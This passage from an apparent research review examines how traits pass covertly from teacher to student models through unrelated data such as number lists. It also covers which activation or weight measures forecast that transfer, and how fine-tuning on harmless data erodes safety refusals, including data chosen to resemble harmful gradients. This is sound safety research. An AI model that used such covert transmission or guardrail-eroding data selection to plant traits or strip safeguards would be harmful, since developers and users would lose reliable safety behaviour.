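Zhao and Zhong compared six ways to predict the matrix, three from output probabilities and three from activations. The best predictor based on outputs compares how two instructions change the numbers a model is likely to produce. If $p_z(c\mid x)$ is the probability of number $c$ after prompt $x$ with instruction $z$, and $p_0(c\mid x)$ is the probability without the instruction, the change is

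$$r_z(c,x)=\log p_z(c\mid x)-\log p_0(c\mid x).$$

The predictor is the cosine between the two sets of changes, after both are adjusted for changes that all the instructions share and for how common each number is. It is high for emerald and green if an instruction to love either colour makes the same numbers more likely. Because cosine is symmetric, it can't predict a case where an emerald teacher promotes green more than a green teacher promotes emerald.

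The best activation-based predictor averages the change in activations that the teacher's instruction causes, adds 0.3 times this vector to the original model's activations at every layer, and measures how much more likely each answer becomes. The next best optimises a vector to make the original model give a particular answer, then computes the cosine similarity between that vector and the change caused by the teacher's instruction.

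The table summarises their correlations with the transfer matrix in 12 settings, each combining one category (colours, cities, animals or trees) with one of three ways of training Qwen2.5-7B. The last two columns weight all settings equally.

| Predictor | Range of correlations | Average correlation | Average variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with the teacher's vector | 0.35 to 0.81 | 0.63 | 42% |
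| Similarity of vectors | 0.28 to 0.81 | 0.59 | 37% |
| Similarity of changes in outputs | 0.28 to 0.72 | 0.52 | 29% |

Steering beat the output-based predictor in all 12 settings, by between 0.04 and 0.20. Vector similarity beat it in ten, tied in one, and lost in one. Looking inside the model therefore gives a consistent but modest improvement. A developer could get more than two thirds of the explained variation from output probabilities alone.

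Zhao and Zhong got the steering result by changing the model's activations and observing its answers to the same ten questions on which they later tested the students. This is closer to a quick trial run of training than to a measurement of where points lie, so it also isn't a geometric reading in the usual sense. The similarity of vectors is a geometric quantity, but one of the vectors comes from an optimisation on those same ten questions. The output-based predictor is at a disadvantage because it never uses the questions about colours or animals.

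A stronger baseline would give the original model the emerald instruction, ask for its favourite colour, and measure how much more likely it becomes to answer "green". This baseline uses the test questions but no activations, and it isn't among the six predictors. Until someone makes that comparison, we can't say how much of the advantage comes from the activations and how much from using the test questions.

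Before computing the correlations, Zhao and Zhong subtracted each matrix's row and column averages. The correlations therefore show which teacher goes with which answer, but not how strongly a teacher's data affect the student overall. A developer worried about a particular dataset would need to know both. The traits are also simple preferences that a model can state in one word, so it isn't clear that the results extend to traits like sycophancy.

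### Readable traces that may come from overfitting

Researchers can often tell from a model's activations what it has already learned, which suggests that training strongly affects their geometry. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals. They ran both versions on random web text, averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens, and added the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model that had learned to love cats from number sequences then responded with "a cozy cat coffee".

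They gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained on. With five chances to question the models, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent without information about the models' activations identified it for 39%, even with 50 chances to question them.

These traces may be so clear because the training data were so narrow. If every example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing all text as slightly related to baking. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference with the original model's component, as Blank and colleagues later did with their student models. This made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting unrelated text, as we would expect if the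 difference was a form of overfitting. The result for a Gemma model was unclear, because replacing its activations along almost any direction did some damage.

Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces considerably, even at one unrelated example for every ten in the fine-tuning set. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. Some models, especially Llama, also learned less from the mixed data, which explains part of the weakening. Broad training like that used to turn a language model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace.

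In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to make small models believe false facts about baking, favour Italian food or bring up submarines. They adjusted the training so that nearly all the models with a given trait showed it about equally often, but four methods for reading activations still gave very different results from one model to the next. The traits were often harder to detect when the researchers had blended them into the model's original preference training, and much harder when a student model had learned them from the outputs of a teacher with a different architecture.

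This matters because most of the forecasts come from equally narrow training. Blank and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 number lists from a single teacher, and Wang and colleagues used datasets in which every example carried the hidden preference. If only one example in a hundred carried it, the average activation would hardly change, and the student might learn the trait through many small changes instead of one large shift. Szablewski and colleagues show that two models can express a trait equally often even when its trace in one is far fainter, so a faint trace in the activations isn't good evidence that a dataset is safe.

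## Forecasting which traits survive further training

Fine-tuning can also remove traits that a developer wanted to keep. The engineer with the robust image classifier faces this problem, and so does a company whose customers fine-tune a language model that has learned to refuse harmful requests. In both cases the trait already exists, so a forecaster can measure it and the geometry around it before the new training begins.

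### How image classifiers lose robustness

In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) started with networks trained to resist adversarial attacks. They divided a network into 17 blocks, reset the last few to random weights, and retrained only those blocks on ordinary images. Retraining the final layers made the network slightly more robust, but robustness dropped suddenly as they retrained more blocks. They concluded that robustness came mainly from the features that the final classifier uses, not from the classifier itself.

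They then froze a robust CIFAR-100 network and trained a new final layer on clean CIFAR-10 images. It classified 17.7% of attacked images correctly, whereas an ordinary network treated the same way got none right. A network trained directly against attacks on CIFAR-10 reached 45.8%, so the frozen network had well under half the robustness that direct training achieved. More robustness carried over when the new task resembled the old one. When they split CIFAR-100 into two halves, a network trained on one half scored 25.2% on attacked images from the same categories and 15.9% on the other half.

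Retraining the whole network often destroyed the robustness. *CARTL* (2021) describes the same trade-off in networks moved to a new dataset. Retraining a few layers improved both accuracy and robustness, but retraining more layers raised accuracy further while reducing robustness to almost nothing. Shafahi and colleagues borrowed methods from lifelong learning to prevent this forgetting, and BIRD is a later remedy for the same problem.

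### How a new output layer distorts good features

One cause of the damage is the new output layer, which starts untrained. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten datasets, each with a shifted test set. Fine-tuning was more accurate on familiar kinds of images (85% against 83%) but less accurate on the shifted ones (59% against 66%).

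A network with three weights shows why. It computes

$$f(x)=v\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2),$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the pretrained feature weights and $v$ is the new output weight. Suppose the right answer is always $x_1+x_2$ and pretraining has left both feature weights at 1, which is ideal. The output weight starts at 0, and every training input happens to have $x_2=0$.

Linear probing changes only $v$, which rises to 1, and the network is correct on every input. Full fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$ together until their product is 1. With very small steps, $v$ ends at 0.79 and $b_1$ at 1.27. The weight $b_2$ stays at 1 because its gradient is proportional to $x_2$. The network is correct on all its training inputs, but for the new input $(0,1)$ it gives 0.79 instead of 1. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion, since training has changed some features and left others unchanged.

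Training the output layer before fine-tuning the whole network prevents the damage in this example, because no error remains that would change the features. In real networks, this two-step procedure changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. It was also 10 points more accurate on the shifted images and 1 point more accurate on familiar ones. But ordinary fine-tuning can be more accurate than linear probing on shifted images when the pretrained features are poor or the shift is small.

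### A limit on how much robustness a new classifier can lose

Feature distortion explains a loss of accuracy on unfamiliar images. For adversarial attacks, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved that the robustness of the representation limits the harm that an attack can do to a linear classifier built on it. They measure the representation with an adversarial sensitivity score,

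$$\mathrm{AS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\epsilon}\lVert g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\rVert_2.$$

Here $g(x)$ is the representation just before the output layer, and $\delta$ is a change to the image no larger than $\epsilon$. The score is the average distance that the worst such change can move an image's representation. If $W$ holds the classifier's weights, then with probability at least $1-\rho$,

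$$L_{\text{attacked}}-L_{\text{clean}}\le C_1\,\lVert W\rVert\,\mathrm{AS}+C_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\rho)}{2n}}.$$

In the proof, the attack moves the representation by a limited distance, and the linear layer can increase that distance by at most a factor that depends on the size of its weights $W$. The loss then changes by at most $C_1$ times the change in the classifier's scores. For the usual classification loss, $C_1$ is 2 and the relevant size of $W$ is the length of its longest row. The last term accounts for measuring only $n$ images, and $C_2$ is the largest possible loss.

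The result holds for a linear classifier, a loss with these two limits, and images drawn independently from the new task, however the representation was trained. For a robust CIFAR-100 network with a new CIFAR-10 classifier, the score was 0.98 and the longest row of weights had length 4.4. The first term therefore allows the loss to rise by up to $2\times4.4\times0.98$, or about 8.6, but it actually rose by 0.74. Across the six transfers tested, the bound was 12 to 55 times the real increase, so it holds but is too loose to predict the size of the increase.

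The score is still useful for comparing tasks, and it needs no labels. Rescaling the activations changes the score, although rotating them doesn't, so comparing the raw scores of two different networks can be misleading.

The table shows each score before transfer, followed by accuracy (%) on attacked images after three kinds of training. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes, and Intel Image contains photographs of landscapes and streets.

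| Robust source | New dataset | Score | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 42.2 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 56.8 | 7.5 | 27.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 56.2 | 40.0 | 36.0 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 85.3 | 85.8 | 85.9 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 15.8 | 38.4 | 44.5 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 0.0 | 63.5 | 73.9 |

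The forecast works well for linear probes on the ImageNet network. The network scored 1.27 on ImageNet, and its robustness survived where the new score was close to 1.27 and disappeared where it was far higher.

The forecast fails with full fine-tuning. The inequality still holds for the fine-tuned network, but only with that network's own score, which isn't known until after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 raised the score of the CIFAR-100 network from 0.98 to 8.93. Among that network's three transfers, the one with the lowest initial score gave the least robust result, the opposite of the expected order. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Nern and colleagues found no predictive relationship for fine-tuning. They suggest that a high score may instead be useful as a sign that linear probing will fail and fine-tuning is worth trying.

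The last column also shows that training the output layer first helped in all three transfers from ImageNet but left the CIFAR-100 network with almost no robustness on CIFAR-10. Keeping the features of clean images roughly in place apparently doesn't stop the features from becoming sensitive to tiny changes in those images.

Later theory has explained more about frozen features than about retrained ones. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) analyses a simplified network whose inputs are combinations of a few underlying features. Adversarial pretraining can lead each hidden unit to respond to just one of these features, and a new classifier trained on clean data then inherits the robustness. Ordinary pretraining can reach an equally low loss with units that respond to mixtures of features, in which case the new classifier is not robust. This is a reason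 to expect robustness to carry over, but again only while the pretrained weights stay fixed.

### Persona vectors that last through training

Language models go through several rounds of training in which every weight can change, so it would be surprising if a direction stayed useful throughout. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* looked for such directions in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published saved copies from throughout its training. The researchers took 17 copies from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from each copy that could write well enough.

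A model at this stage doesn't follow instructions, so the usual method was adapted. Each prompt described a character called Alex who had the trait or its opposite, and the model continued a story about what Alex would do. The experiment then measured how much steering with each vector raised the trait score.

Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, because the method works only once the model can write coherent text. The evil vector reached roughly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

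Vectors from early in pretraining could also steer the finished chat model, although later ones generally had a larger effect. The early vectors worked despite being far from their final direction. The cosine between the earliest vectors and those from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, an angle of more than 70 degrees. If only the part along the final direction mattered, such a vector would move the model about 30% as far as the final vector would.

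The results were broadly similar in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data, although its earliest available copy was already 1.4% of the way through pretraining. The main exception was the evil trait, whose vectors from the first 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished chat model. A direction that still works after one developer's post-training can therefore be nearly useless after another's.

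### When a direction outlasts the behaviour

OLMo's post-training, which turned a text predictor into an assistant, had three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, direct preference optimization (DPO), and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the impoliteness vector's effect but strengthened those of the other three vectors. The evil and sycophancy vectors lost much of their effect only during DPO, and reinforcement learning changed little.

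The researchers conclude that pretraining creates these traits and that post-training mostly adjusts how strongly the model expresses them. Their measurements support a narrower claim, because they record how much adding the vector increases a trait, not how often the model shows the trait without steering. For example, the base model's ordinary answers scored an average of 1.6 out of 100 for evil, and steering raised the score by 12.8 points, so the direction was present and effective in a model that almost never behaved that way.

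If a sycophancy vector still works after post-training, the model can still flatter, and later fine-tuning might bring the behaviour back. The second inference is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by taking several models that flatter equally rarely but respond differently to the vector, fine-tuning them all on the same data, and checking whether the most responsive ones start flattering again first.

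A developer who wants to keep a trait can be falsely reassured when its direction survives further training. Earlier work cited in the same study found that language models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions. After fine-tuning, a model might therefore still represent a request as harmful but comply with it, and a developer who checked only the harmfulness direction would see no change.

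### Separation of safe and harmful prompts

Some researchers have looked at the distance between a model's representations of safe and harmful prompts as a possible sign of safety. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (Haldar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why safety training might push these representations apart. The paper proves that DPO and several similar methods amount to estimating a divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between good and bad responses. In doing so, the model implicitly learns to classify each prompt as safe or harmful, and the two groups of representations separate.

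To measure the separation, they use the Bhattacharyya distance. If $p$ and $q$ are the distributions of the two groups' representations,

$$D_B=-\ln\int\sqrt{p(h)\,q(h)}\,dh.$$

The distance is zero when the groups coincide and grows as they overlap less. For two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.5 when their centres are 2 apart and 2 when they are 4 apart. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) applies the measure to last-layer activations at the final token of each prompt. In that study, all the safety-trained versions of Qwen-7B separated the two groups more than the base model did, by amounts that depended on the training method.

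In Haldar and colleagues' comparisons, models with more separation resisted more attacks, and the relationship was statistically significant. Training on examples of complying with safe requests and refusing harmful ones produced more separation and safer models than training on ordinary preference data.

This is good evidence that the measure can indicate how safe a model currently is. It is weaker evidence that separation makes the model safe, since more effective training could increase both separation and safety. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* reduces this worry somewhat by comparing languages within the same model. In languages with little training text, harmful prompts were less separated from harmless ones than in English, and models refused harmful prompts less often. But a shortage of safety training in those languages could explain both.

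Separation between harmful and harmless prompts can also come from vocabulary. In an exploratory forum post, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Maruyama and Pace report that a harmfulness direction ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones over 90% of the time in a nearly untrained copy of OLMo. When they reworded the test prompts, this fell to between 60% and 80%. A newly initialised network has learned nothing about harm, so the direction must have been picking up particular words. Comparing a safety-trained model with its own base model on the same prompts, as Haldar and colleagues did, removes much of this problem, but a distance measured in one model alone is hard to interpret.

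None of these studies tests durability, because they measure separation and safety in the same model at the same time. If two models refuse equally often, the one with more widely separated prompts might keep its refusals longer under fine-tuning, since its representations would have to move further before the groups mixed. The classifier on the robust CIFAR-100 features is a reason not to rely on this expectation, because its excellent initial score did not predict the result of full fine-tuning.

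### Training the arrangement of moral categories

A more direct test is to change the geometry and see whether behaviour changes too. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, began with prototype theory, the idea that people organise a concept around its central examples. Torturing an animal is a central example of cruelty, while a cutting remark is a marginal one. People can recognise an unfamiliar form of cruelty by judging how similar it is to the central examples.

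Across 23 language models, internal representations often failed to separate opposed moral categories or to preserve gradations within a category. Larger models and models at later stages of safety training had the same problem.

The researchers then trained models in two ways on the same 251,334 human moral judgements. Standard training on responses taught the models to give the intended judgements, but left the arrangement of moral categories largely unchanged and made the models more vulnerable to adversarial prompts. Representational similarity optimisation instead trained the activations to match the categories in the human judgements, without supervising any responses. It improved explicit moral judgements less, but consistently made models of different sizes more robust across several benchmarks and kinds of attack.

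This result is the best evidence so far that pairwise structure matters for a behavioural property of language models. Both methods used the same judgements, so extra moral information can't explain the difference. The result also fits the small safety gains that Pogoncheff and Beyeler got by adding a structural penalty to DPO.

Other studies find more moral structure in ordinary models. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), models learn from pretraining alone to separate moral themes, such as care and fairness, in a way that resembles how humans separate them. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained a probe for each of six such themes and found related but distinct directions, with an average cosine of 0.26 between them. These results needn't contradict the finding about the 23 models, because a probe can find a direction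 for care even if the examples along it aren't arranged from most to least typical.

The gain is on new inputs, which is the simplest sense of carrying over. Whether safety built into the representation also lasts longer under later fine-tuning is a separate question. One way to test this would be to fine-tune both sets of models on harmless data and compare how much safety remains.

### Forecasting the loss of safety

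Fine-tuning on harmless data often makes language models less safe. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested whether the damage is worse when the new data resemble the model's original safety-training data. They expected safety learned from a narrow set of examples to be easier to disrupt with similar ones.

They ran both datasets through a model without safety training and recorded its last-layer activations at the end of each response. They chose safety examples with the highest or lowest average cosine similarity to the new data, or at random. After safety-training Llama-2 models on each selection, they fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, or SAMSum, a set of conversations with summaries. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses to harmful prompts after fine-tuning.

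| Model | Safety examples | New data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 5,000 | Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| 7B | 5,000 | SAMSum | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| 7B | 1,000 | Alpaca | 48.3 | 56.3 | 45.3 |
| 7B | 1,000 | SAMSum | 55.0 | 48.7 | 47.7 |
| 13B | 5,000 | Alpaca | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| 13B | 5,000 | SAMSum | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |
| 13B | 1,000 | Alpaca | 56.0 | 59.3 | 50.3 |
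| 13B | 1,000 | SAMSum | 85.7 | 80.0 | 77.0 |

The least similar safety data did best in all eight comparisons, which is encouraging because anyone with both datasets can measure similarity in advance. But randomly selected data did worse than the most similar data in three of the four Alpaca comparisons, so damage doesn't rise steadily with similarity. Many of the gaps are also small. The rounding of the original figures suggests about 300 test prompts, and with that many, a four-point difference could easily arise by chance.

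The largest gap, 10.3 points, was between high- and low-similarity 13B models trained on 5,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned on SAMSum. Part of it probably existed before fine-tuning, when the high-similarity models averaged 16.7% unsafe responses and the low-similarity ones 10.3%. The amount of safety data was a stronger predictor than its similarity. Models trained on all 7,700 or so examples gave 53.3% unsafe responses after the same fine-tuning, far fewer than those trained on even the least similar 5,000.

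A forecaster also has to do better than simply predicting that fine-tuning will do serious damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) examined gradient conflict, which occurs when the update from a new example would undo what safety training taught. The researchers fine-tuned all of a model's weights on 100 harmless examples. In one condition, choosing examples with little conflict lowered the success rate of attacks from 83% to 54%. Conflict therefore helped to predict how bad the damage would be, but even the examples with the least conflict left the success rate above 52% in every condition.

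A single measure of drift can also hide which kinds of refusal a model has lost. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) uses the layers most sensitive to safety to rank training examples by how much they are expected to harm it. Fine-tuning Llama models on the 1,000 lowest-ranked examples kept their representations of harmful prompts close to the original, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-ranked shifted them markedly. After training on the highest-ranked examples, the model complied much more often with requests about disinformation and phishing, but not significantly more often with requests about physical harm.

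Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, dispute that similar data are the main danger and look at the model's weights instead. Near the original weights, the loss of safety is approximately

$$\Delta u\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights and $F$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sharply the model's safe responses depend on each direction in weight space. Suppose $F$ is 100 along one direction and 0.01 along another. A step of 0.1 costs 0.5 along the first and 0.00005 along the second. In the models tested, a few directions of the first kind accounted for most of the sensitivity.

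Fine-tuning on unrelated data should rarely move a model along these few sensitive directions, and at first it may not. But the curvature of the new task's loss can bend the model's path towards them. The researchers prove that under certain conditions the distance moved along these directions grows at least with the square of training time. The loss of safety grows with the square of that distance, and so with the fourth power of time, which means doubling a short training run could multiply the damage by 16. This could explain why some models seem stable for a while and then fail suddenly. It would also explain why a check at the start of training gives false reassurance. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) makes the same argument for tracking how far the weights drift towards danger over the whole run.

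Calculating the curvature took too much computation, so Springer and colleagues tested a simpler overlap score, which puts the actual change in weights into the formula above. They fine-tuned two models, with 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters, on seven datasets. When they trained all the weights, the score was generally higher for the datasets that did more damage. When they used low-rank adaptation, the score had no clear relationship to the damage.

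The paper describes the score as a way to assess risk before deployment, and computing it requires no safety test. But it does require the change in weights, so a developer has to fine-tune the model first, and by then she could test whether it still refuses harmful requests. Two of the damaging datasets that the score identified contained bad medical advice and risky financial advice, which someone reading the data would probably have noticed. Reading would not have revealed the risk in a set of 100 ordinary Alpaca instructions, chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data, but the overlap score didn't clearly distinguish them from the safe datasets either.

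## Whether the two models must share a starting point

A student model usually picks up a preference for owls from its teacher's lists of numbers only if it starts from the same weights as the teacher, or from closely matched ones. But BIRD transferred robustness between networks with different architectures, which couldn't share weights. A useful prediction of what will transfer between two models has to account for both results.

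The starting weights that matter here are the last ones the teacher and student had in common. For a language model, these are usually the weights of a trained base model that is then fine-tuned in two different ways, rather than the random weights at the start of pretraining.

### Why a small step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that when teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any teacher output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs.

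The main idea is short enough to give here for a squared-error loss. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\Delta_T$ the small change that training made to the teacher. The matrix $J$ records how fast each output on an input $x$ changes with each weight at $\theta_0$. The teacher's output on $x$ then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes a step of size $\eta$ to reduce that difference, its own weights change by

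$$\Delta_S\approx\eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S^\top\Delta_T\approx\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so in this approximation the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves closer whenever training changed the teacher's output on $x$, even if $x$ has nothing to do with owls. If $\Delta_T$ was a gradient step that increased the teacher's preference for owls, the student's step slightly increases its own preference for them too.

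A student that starts from different weights has a different matrix in place of $J$. Most of the gap between its outputs and the teacher's also comes from their unrelated starting weights rather than from what the teacher learned. The product can therefore have either sign.

The proof covers a single training step, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines a full training run. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits and had three extra outputs that its training objective did not include. A student with the same starting weights then learned to match only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student averaged 55.3% accuracy on real digits, where chance is 10%.

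On 78% of steps, the student's update also pointed in a direction that improved digit classification, but only slightly. The average cosine between the two gradients was 0.0075, so they were nearly perpendicular. When Kitkana and Arora removed the helpful part of each update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, about chance, yet the student matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before. Two students can therefore match the teacher equally well on the outputs they train on even if only one of them can classify digits.

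### Which part of the starting point matters

A network with one hidden unit shows that requiring the same starting weights is stricter than necessary. The hidden unit multiplies the input by $w$. The network then multiplies the result by a digit weight to get its digit output and by an auxiliary weight to get its auxiliary output. The teacher begins with $w=1$, a digit weight of 2 and an auxiliary weight of 3. Training on digits raises $w$ to 1.1, so for an input of 1 the teacher's digit output is 2.2 and its auxiliary output is 3.3. Each student in the table changes only $w$, until its auxiliary output is also 3.3.

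| Student | $w$ before | Digit weight | Auxiliary weight | $w$ after | Digit output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Different hidden weight | −1 | 2 | 3 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Every sign flipped | −1 | −2 | −3 | −1.1 | 2.2 |
| Different auxiliary weight | 1 | 2 | −3 | −1.1 | −2.2 |

Three of the four students end with the teacher's digit output, although two of them started from different weights. These three have the same relation between their two output weights as the teacher. Flipping every sign makes no difference, because it is the one-dimensional version of rotating a layer along with the weights applied to it.

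*Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for a digit classifier. It reports that transfer doesn't require closely matched starting weights, but does depend on compatible output heads, the final weights that produce each group of outputs.

This fits the results when all the starting weights differ, since the output weights then differ too. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that a student with the teacher's starting weights reached 75.2% accuracy on digits, while one with different starting weights reached 9.5%. Training only the hidden layer, with the output weights frozen at their shared values, still gave 73.1%.

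### The digit experiments of Chauhan and Shah

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, investigated what blocks this route between teacher and student. Their set-up was much like Kitkana and Arora's, with a shared starting point, three auxiliary outputs and a student trained only on random noise. Each network had two hidden layers of 512 units, and the student classified 54.3% of real digits correctly.

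The auxiliary outputs might contain enough information about the digits on their own, or the shared start might give both networks a common set of coordinates that makes the information usable. An experiment to separate these explanations varied the teacher's learning rate, which sets the size of its training steps. A higher rate generally takes the teacher further from the shared start.

| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher accuracy (%) | Student accuracy (%) |
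|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 75.5 | 43.2 |
| 0.0001 | 91.9 | 56.8 |
| 0.0003 | 94.3 | 54.3 |
| 0.001 | 96.2 | 49.9 |
| 0.003 | 96.6 | 27.5 |
| 0.01 | 94.8 | 10.4 |
| 0.03 | 56.1 | 10.1 |

When the learning rate rose from 0.001 to 0.01, the student's accuracy fell from 49.9% to chance, while the teacher's stayed near 95%. An accurate teacher is therefore not enough for the student to learn. We would expect this from a theorem about small changes. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, found the same rise and fall in another digit network and in a quantum network, and they also attribute the fall to the teacher moving too far from the shared starting point.

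Chauhan and Shah argue that a lack of information can't be the limit, because the auxiliary outputs contained 1.79 bits about the digit at the highest of those learning rates and 1.84 bits at the default one. But only images of digits have labels, so these figures describe the teacher's outputs on digits, while the student saw only the teacher's outputs on noise. The outputs on noise might have become less informative at high learning rates, which the measurement wouldn't have detected.

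Freezing parts of the student gives more direct evidence. Freezing the first layer reduced accuracy from 42.3% to 15.2%, while freezing the output layer reduced it only to 38.2%, a drop within the noise. The student apparently learns by adjusting its early weights to suit the output weights it already has.

Giving the student new random output weights reduced accuracy from 64.3% to 9.3%. Replacing only the three auxiliary rows reduced it to 38.0%, a less clear-cut result than in the one-unit example. The student can relearn those rows during training, which may be why some of the transfer remained.

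The two baselines, 42.3% and 64.3%, come from different sets of five runs, and the default condition in the table scored 54.3%. So differences of a few points between experiments mean little.

In another test, the student matched the average auxiliary outputs of several teachers, with each added teacher starting from its own random weights. Accuracy fell from 64.3% with one teacher to 34.8% with two and 19.8% with five. Averaging also shrinks the outputs, but when Chauhan and Shah scaled them back up, accuracy was even lower, at about 14%. They suggest using several teachers to block unwanted traits, but haven't tested whether the skills a developer wants would still transfer.

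### Why no CKA threshold follows

Chauhan and Shah varied the starting point gradually by adding a random change to the teacher's initial weights and increasing it in 16 steps. CKA between the teacher's and student's second hidden layers fell along with the student's accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98. Transfer had fallen by about half at a CKA of 0.85 and had disappeared below about 0.70.

Even for this one small network, no single CKA threshold separates transfer from no transfer, so a developer could not use 0.70 as a safety limit. In the learning-rate experiment, transfer disappeared completely when the teacher trained too aggressively, although CKA fell only from 0.96 to 0.89. When the starting weights differed slightly instead, the same score of 0.89 came with substantial transfer.

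The correlation of 0.98 is also less impressive than it looks. Only one thing varied across the 16 steps, so any quantity that falls steadily as the starting points move apart would correlate strongly with accuracy. The size of the random change might have predicted accuracy as well, without any measurement of activations.

CKA also leaves out the output weights, which seem to matter most. In the one-unit example, all four students have a CKA of 1 with the teacher because their hidden units differ from the teacher's only in scale or sign. Yet one of these students learns the opposite of what the teacher learned.

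A better predictor would measure how much of the teacher's change shows up in the outputs the student copies. Zhang and Chen propose one. Let $\Delta_T$ again be the teacher's weight change, $\Delta_{\text{pub}}$ the part of it that one could reconstruct from those outputs, and $g$ the direction in weight space that most affects the hidden behaviour. Their score is

$$\chi=\frac{g^\top\Delta_{\text{pub}}}{g^\top\Delta_T}.$$

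They tested it on teachers that had learned to confuse trousers with sandals. Each student started from the same clean network as its teacher and was trained only to match the teacher's answers about digits. In convolutional networks, a common design for images, $\chi$ was about zero and the student picked up almost none of the confusion. In a narrow fully connected network, $\chi$ was 0.11 and the student showed 41% as much confusion as the teacher. In the quantum network, the figures were 0.73 and 95%.

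So a shared starting point doesn't guarantee much transfer, and $\chi$ ranked these designs correctly. However, $\chi$ describes changes in weights, not the arrangement of activations. A developer also has to know which behaviour she is worried about to compute $g$.

### Language models with different starting points

Cloud and colleagues found that a GPT-4.1 nano student picked up a preference from numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher, but a Qwen2.5 student did not. Preferences generally did not pass between different GPT models either. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which transmitted preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release about the published version of the paper, more cautiously describes the effect as occurring mainly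 when the two models are the same.

Blank and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 students of five sizes on numbers generated by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher that favoured cats. The student of the same size named cats as its favourite animal 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0% before training. For the other four sizes, the change ranged from a drop of 3.7 percentage points to a rise of 0.7. Preferences for cats, dogs and tigers also failed to transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction.

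The pattern seems to hold for skills too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher that had learned to count letters improved a Qwen student through its answers to unrelated instructions. A Nemotron student trained on such answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student and 9.8% before training.

A shared starting point is now hard to defend as a strict requirement, although *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concludes that it is one. Its argument is that a student can trace a pattern in the numbers back to the right preference only if it has the same internal structures as the teacher, which is a good explanation of why transfer is usually strongest within one model.

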